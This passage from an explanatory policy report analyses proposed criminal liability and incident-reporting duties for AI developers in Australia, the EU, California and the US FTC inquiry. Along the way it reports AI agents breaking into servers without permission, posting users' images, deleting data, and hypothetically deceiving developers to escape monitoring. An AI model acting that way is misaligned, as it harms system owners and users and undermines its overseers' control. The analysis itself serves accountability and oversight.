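The bribery offence depends on another person's crime, which Parliament has already defined. An AI agent cannot commit a crime, so a law applying the model to AI would have to define "harmful conduct" from scratch. If the definition included every unauthorised access, it could cover an agent that tried an obvious web address and reached a page its owner had meant to hide. If it required serious injury or financial damage, it would probably not cover the Medicare break-in.

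### The case for and against the offence

The main argument for the offence is that it would apply to decisions developers make, such as how to isolate a test and whether anybody watches it, even though they can't choose each of a model's actions. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded", comparing the current excuse to that of a person holding a gun.

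Michael Duffy, a legal academic at Monash University, welcomes the government's interest but expects it will be hard to prove fault and decide which harms were foreseeable, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. Foreseeability should become easier to judge as incidents accumulate. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025) describes an Australian privacy case from October 2025 in which the Federal Court judged whether a company had taken "reasonable steps" in light of what the company knew about current cyber threats. If courts took the same approach to AI, a developer in 2027 would struggle to argue that it did not know about the break-ins of 2026.

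Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney thinks civil penalties would be more useful. He compares them to workplace safety law, where unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can lead to criminal charges. This approach seems to fit most agent incidents better, because a regulator can prove a civil case more easily and a misconfigured test environment looks more like a safety lapse than fraud.

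The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues instead that AI companies are too rich for fines to work and that the people in charge should face criminal liability. But the proposed offence applies to companies, which a court cannot imprison. To meet Walsh's objection, Parliament would have to create a separate offence for executives.

The strongest practical objection is that a developer that expects to be prosecuted has a reason not to search its own records, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic found many of their incidents. Skansen's conviction after it had reported itself is a discouraging precedent. Legislators could reduce the problem by treating a thorough search as one of the reasonable steps, so that a company that did not search would be in a worse position than one that searched and reported what it found.

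The proposal also covers only the model's developer, which in the PocketOS case would be Anthropic. Railway's instant deletion and Cursor's weak guardrails would fall outside the offence, although either company could have prevented the loss.

### Three kinds of reporting rule

Existing law requires reports after some incidents, but the rules differ in what triggers a report.

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, must report to national authorities. This duty has little practical effect so far, because in 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the high-risk requirements until December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of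 practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ordinary data-breach law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to almost any organisation that holds information about people.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
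|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, most capable models | Serious incidents, which under the code include serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach under the code | EU AI Office |
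| SB 53 | Death or injury from a loss of control or from stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or deception of the developer that markedly raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour case |
| GDPR | A breach of security affecting personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |

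### One intrusion under each rule

Suppose a developer's agent is researching the price of machine parts. It gets into a manufacturer's server without permission, reads some configuration files and writes a small test file. It doesn't open any personal data, nobody gets hurt and the server keeps working.

The AI Act's high-risk rule does not require the developer to report the intrusion, because a general research agent is not normally a high-risk system and the intrusion caused none of the harms the rule lists.

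The duty to report is less clear for the most capable models. If the agent runs on such a model and its developer has signed the code, the developer may have to tell the AI Office within five days. The developer would have to decide whether reading a few files amounts to a "serious" breach. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the Act does not cover an unreleased model at all.

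SB 53 almost certainly does not apply. Nobody was killed or injured, and the harm was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The answer might change if the agent had deceived its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

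The GDPR does not apply because the agent reached no personal data. If one of the files had contained employees' names and addresses, opening it could have counted as a breach, even if the agent had not copied it. But the duty to report would have fallen mainly on the manufacturer, which held the data, and its 72-hour deadline would have started only when it became aware of the breach. The developer, which had the evidence, would have had no equivalent duty under these rules to tell the manufacturer.

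The four rules therefore require at most one report, which goes to an office in Brussels. None of them requires the developer to warn the server's owner, who needs the warning most. A contract might require this, but the two companies have probably never dealt with each other.

### Closing the reporting gap

At the Australian hearing in October, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a legal duty to report. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* notes that the United States does not generally require companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour they find, though members of Congress have introduced a bill. In Britain, a House of Commons committee listed ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards, including inadequate liability arrangements and the lack of mandatory reporting for incidents and near misses, according to Society for Computers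 & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Australia's Recommendation 3 would cover the imaginary intrusion because it depends on what the agent did, rather than how much harm resulted. The agent's conduct is a better trigger for a first warning, since the owner can fix the flaw before a criminal finds it. But an agent's unusual request to a public website might also qualify, and a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports could overlook an important one. A law could reduce the number of trivial reports by requiring a report only when an agent gets past an access control or changes something on a system it had no permission to use.

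The deadline also needs a clear starting point. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August. A 72-hour limit from that date would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August, but OpenAI sent its email on 10 September. Kwon told the hearing that Altman did not know about the break-in when he met Marles on 1 September, although others in the company did. It would make more sense for the deadline to run from when any team responsible for security learns of the incident. If it ran only from when the chief executive found out, a company could gain time by being slow to tell them.

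OpenAI took weeks to discover the break-in, and no deadline of this kind would have shortened that time. To speed up discovery, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents or search their records, so the committee's call for active risk monitoring may matter as much as its deadlines.

Companies will also want to know how regulators may use their reports. Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 already limits how the national cyber security coordinator can use information that organisations volunteer, as Corrs Chambers Westgarth explain. The parliamentary committee wants to extend similar protection to compulsory reports about unauthorised activity. Under its proposal, regulators could not base a penalty on the report itself, but they could still impose one based on their own investigation.

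This is a reasonable bargain, but the details will be difficult to work out. When a victim has noticed nothing, almost all the evidence is in the developer's records. Protecting only the wording of the report would achieve very little, but if the protection also covered those records, a company could make itself nearly immune by reporting everything.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The United States is meanwhile using a law that predates AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026. It confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

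On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are a form of subpoena. Curi (2026) broke the news in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and the agency confirmed it to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency has not accused either company of breaking the law.

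The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Because the injury must be to consumers, this test suits some agent incidents better than others. The 53 users whose images OpenAI's agents posted online are clearly consumers, but Hugging Face and a government statistics service are less obvious examples. A deception case would depend on what the companies had told the public about their safeguards, which may be why the FTC asked for marketing material.

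The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested a tougher rule. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, he said in September that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for any harm if the tests lead to hacks. Victims would then not have to prove carelessness. The rule would not have helped Services Australia, because the agent that broke into its server was not taking a cybersecurity test.

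The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the broad ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It more often obtains an order that requires the company to change its practices, and can seek fines if the company later violates the order. Such an order could force OpenAI or Anthropic to test its agents differently, even without a fine.
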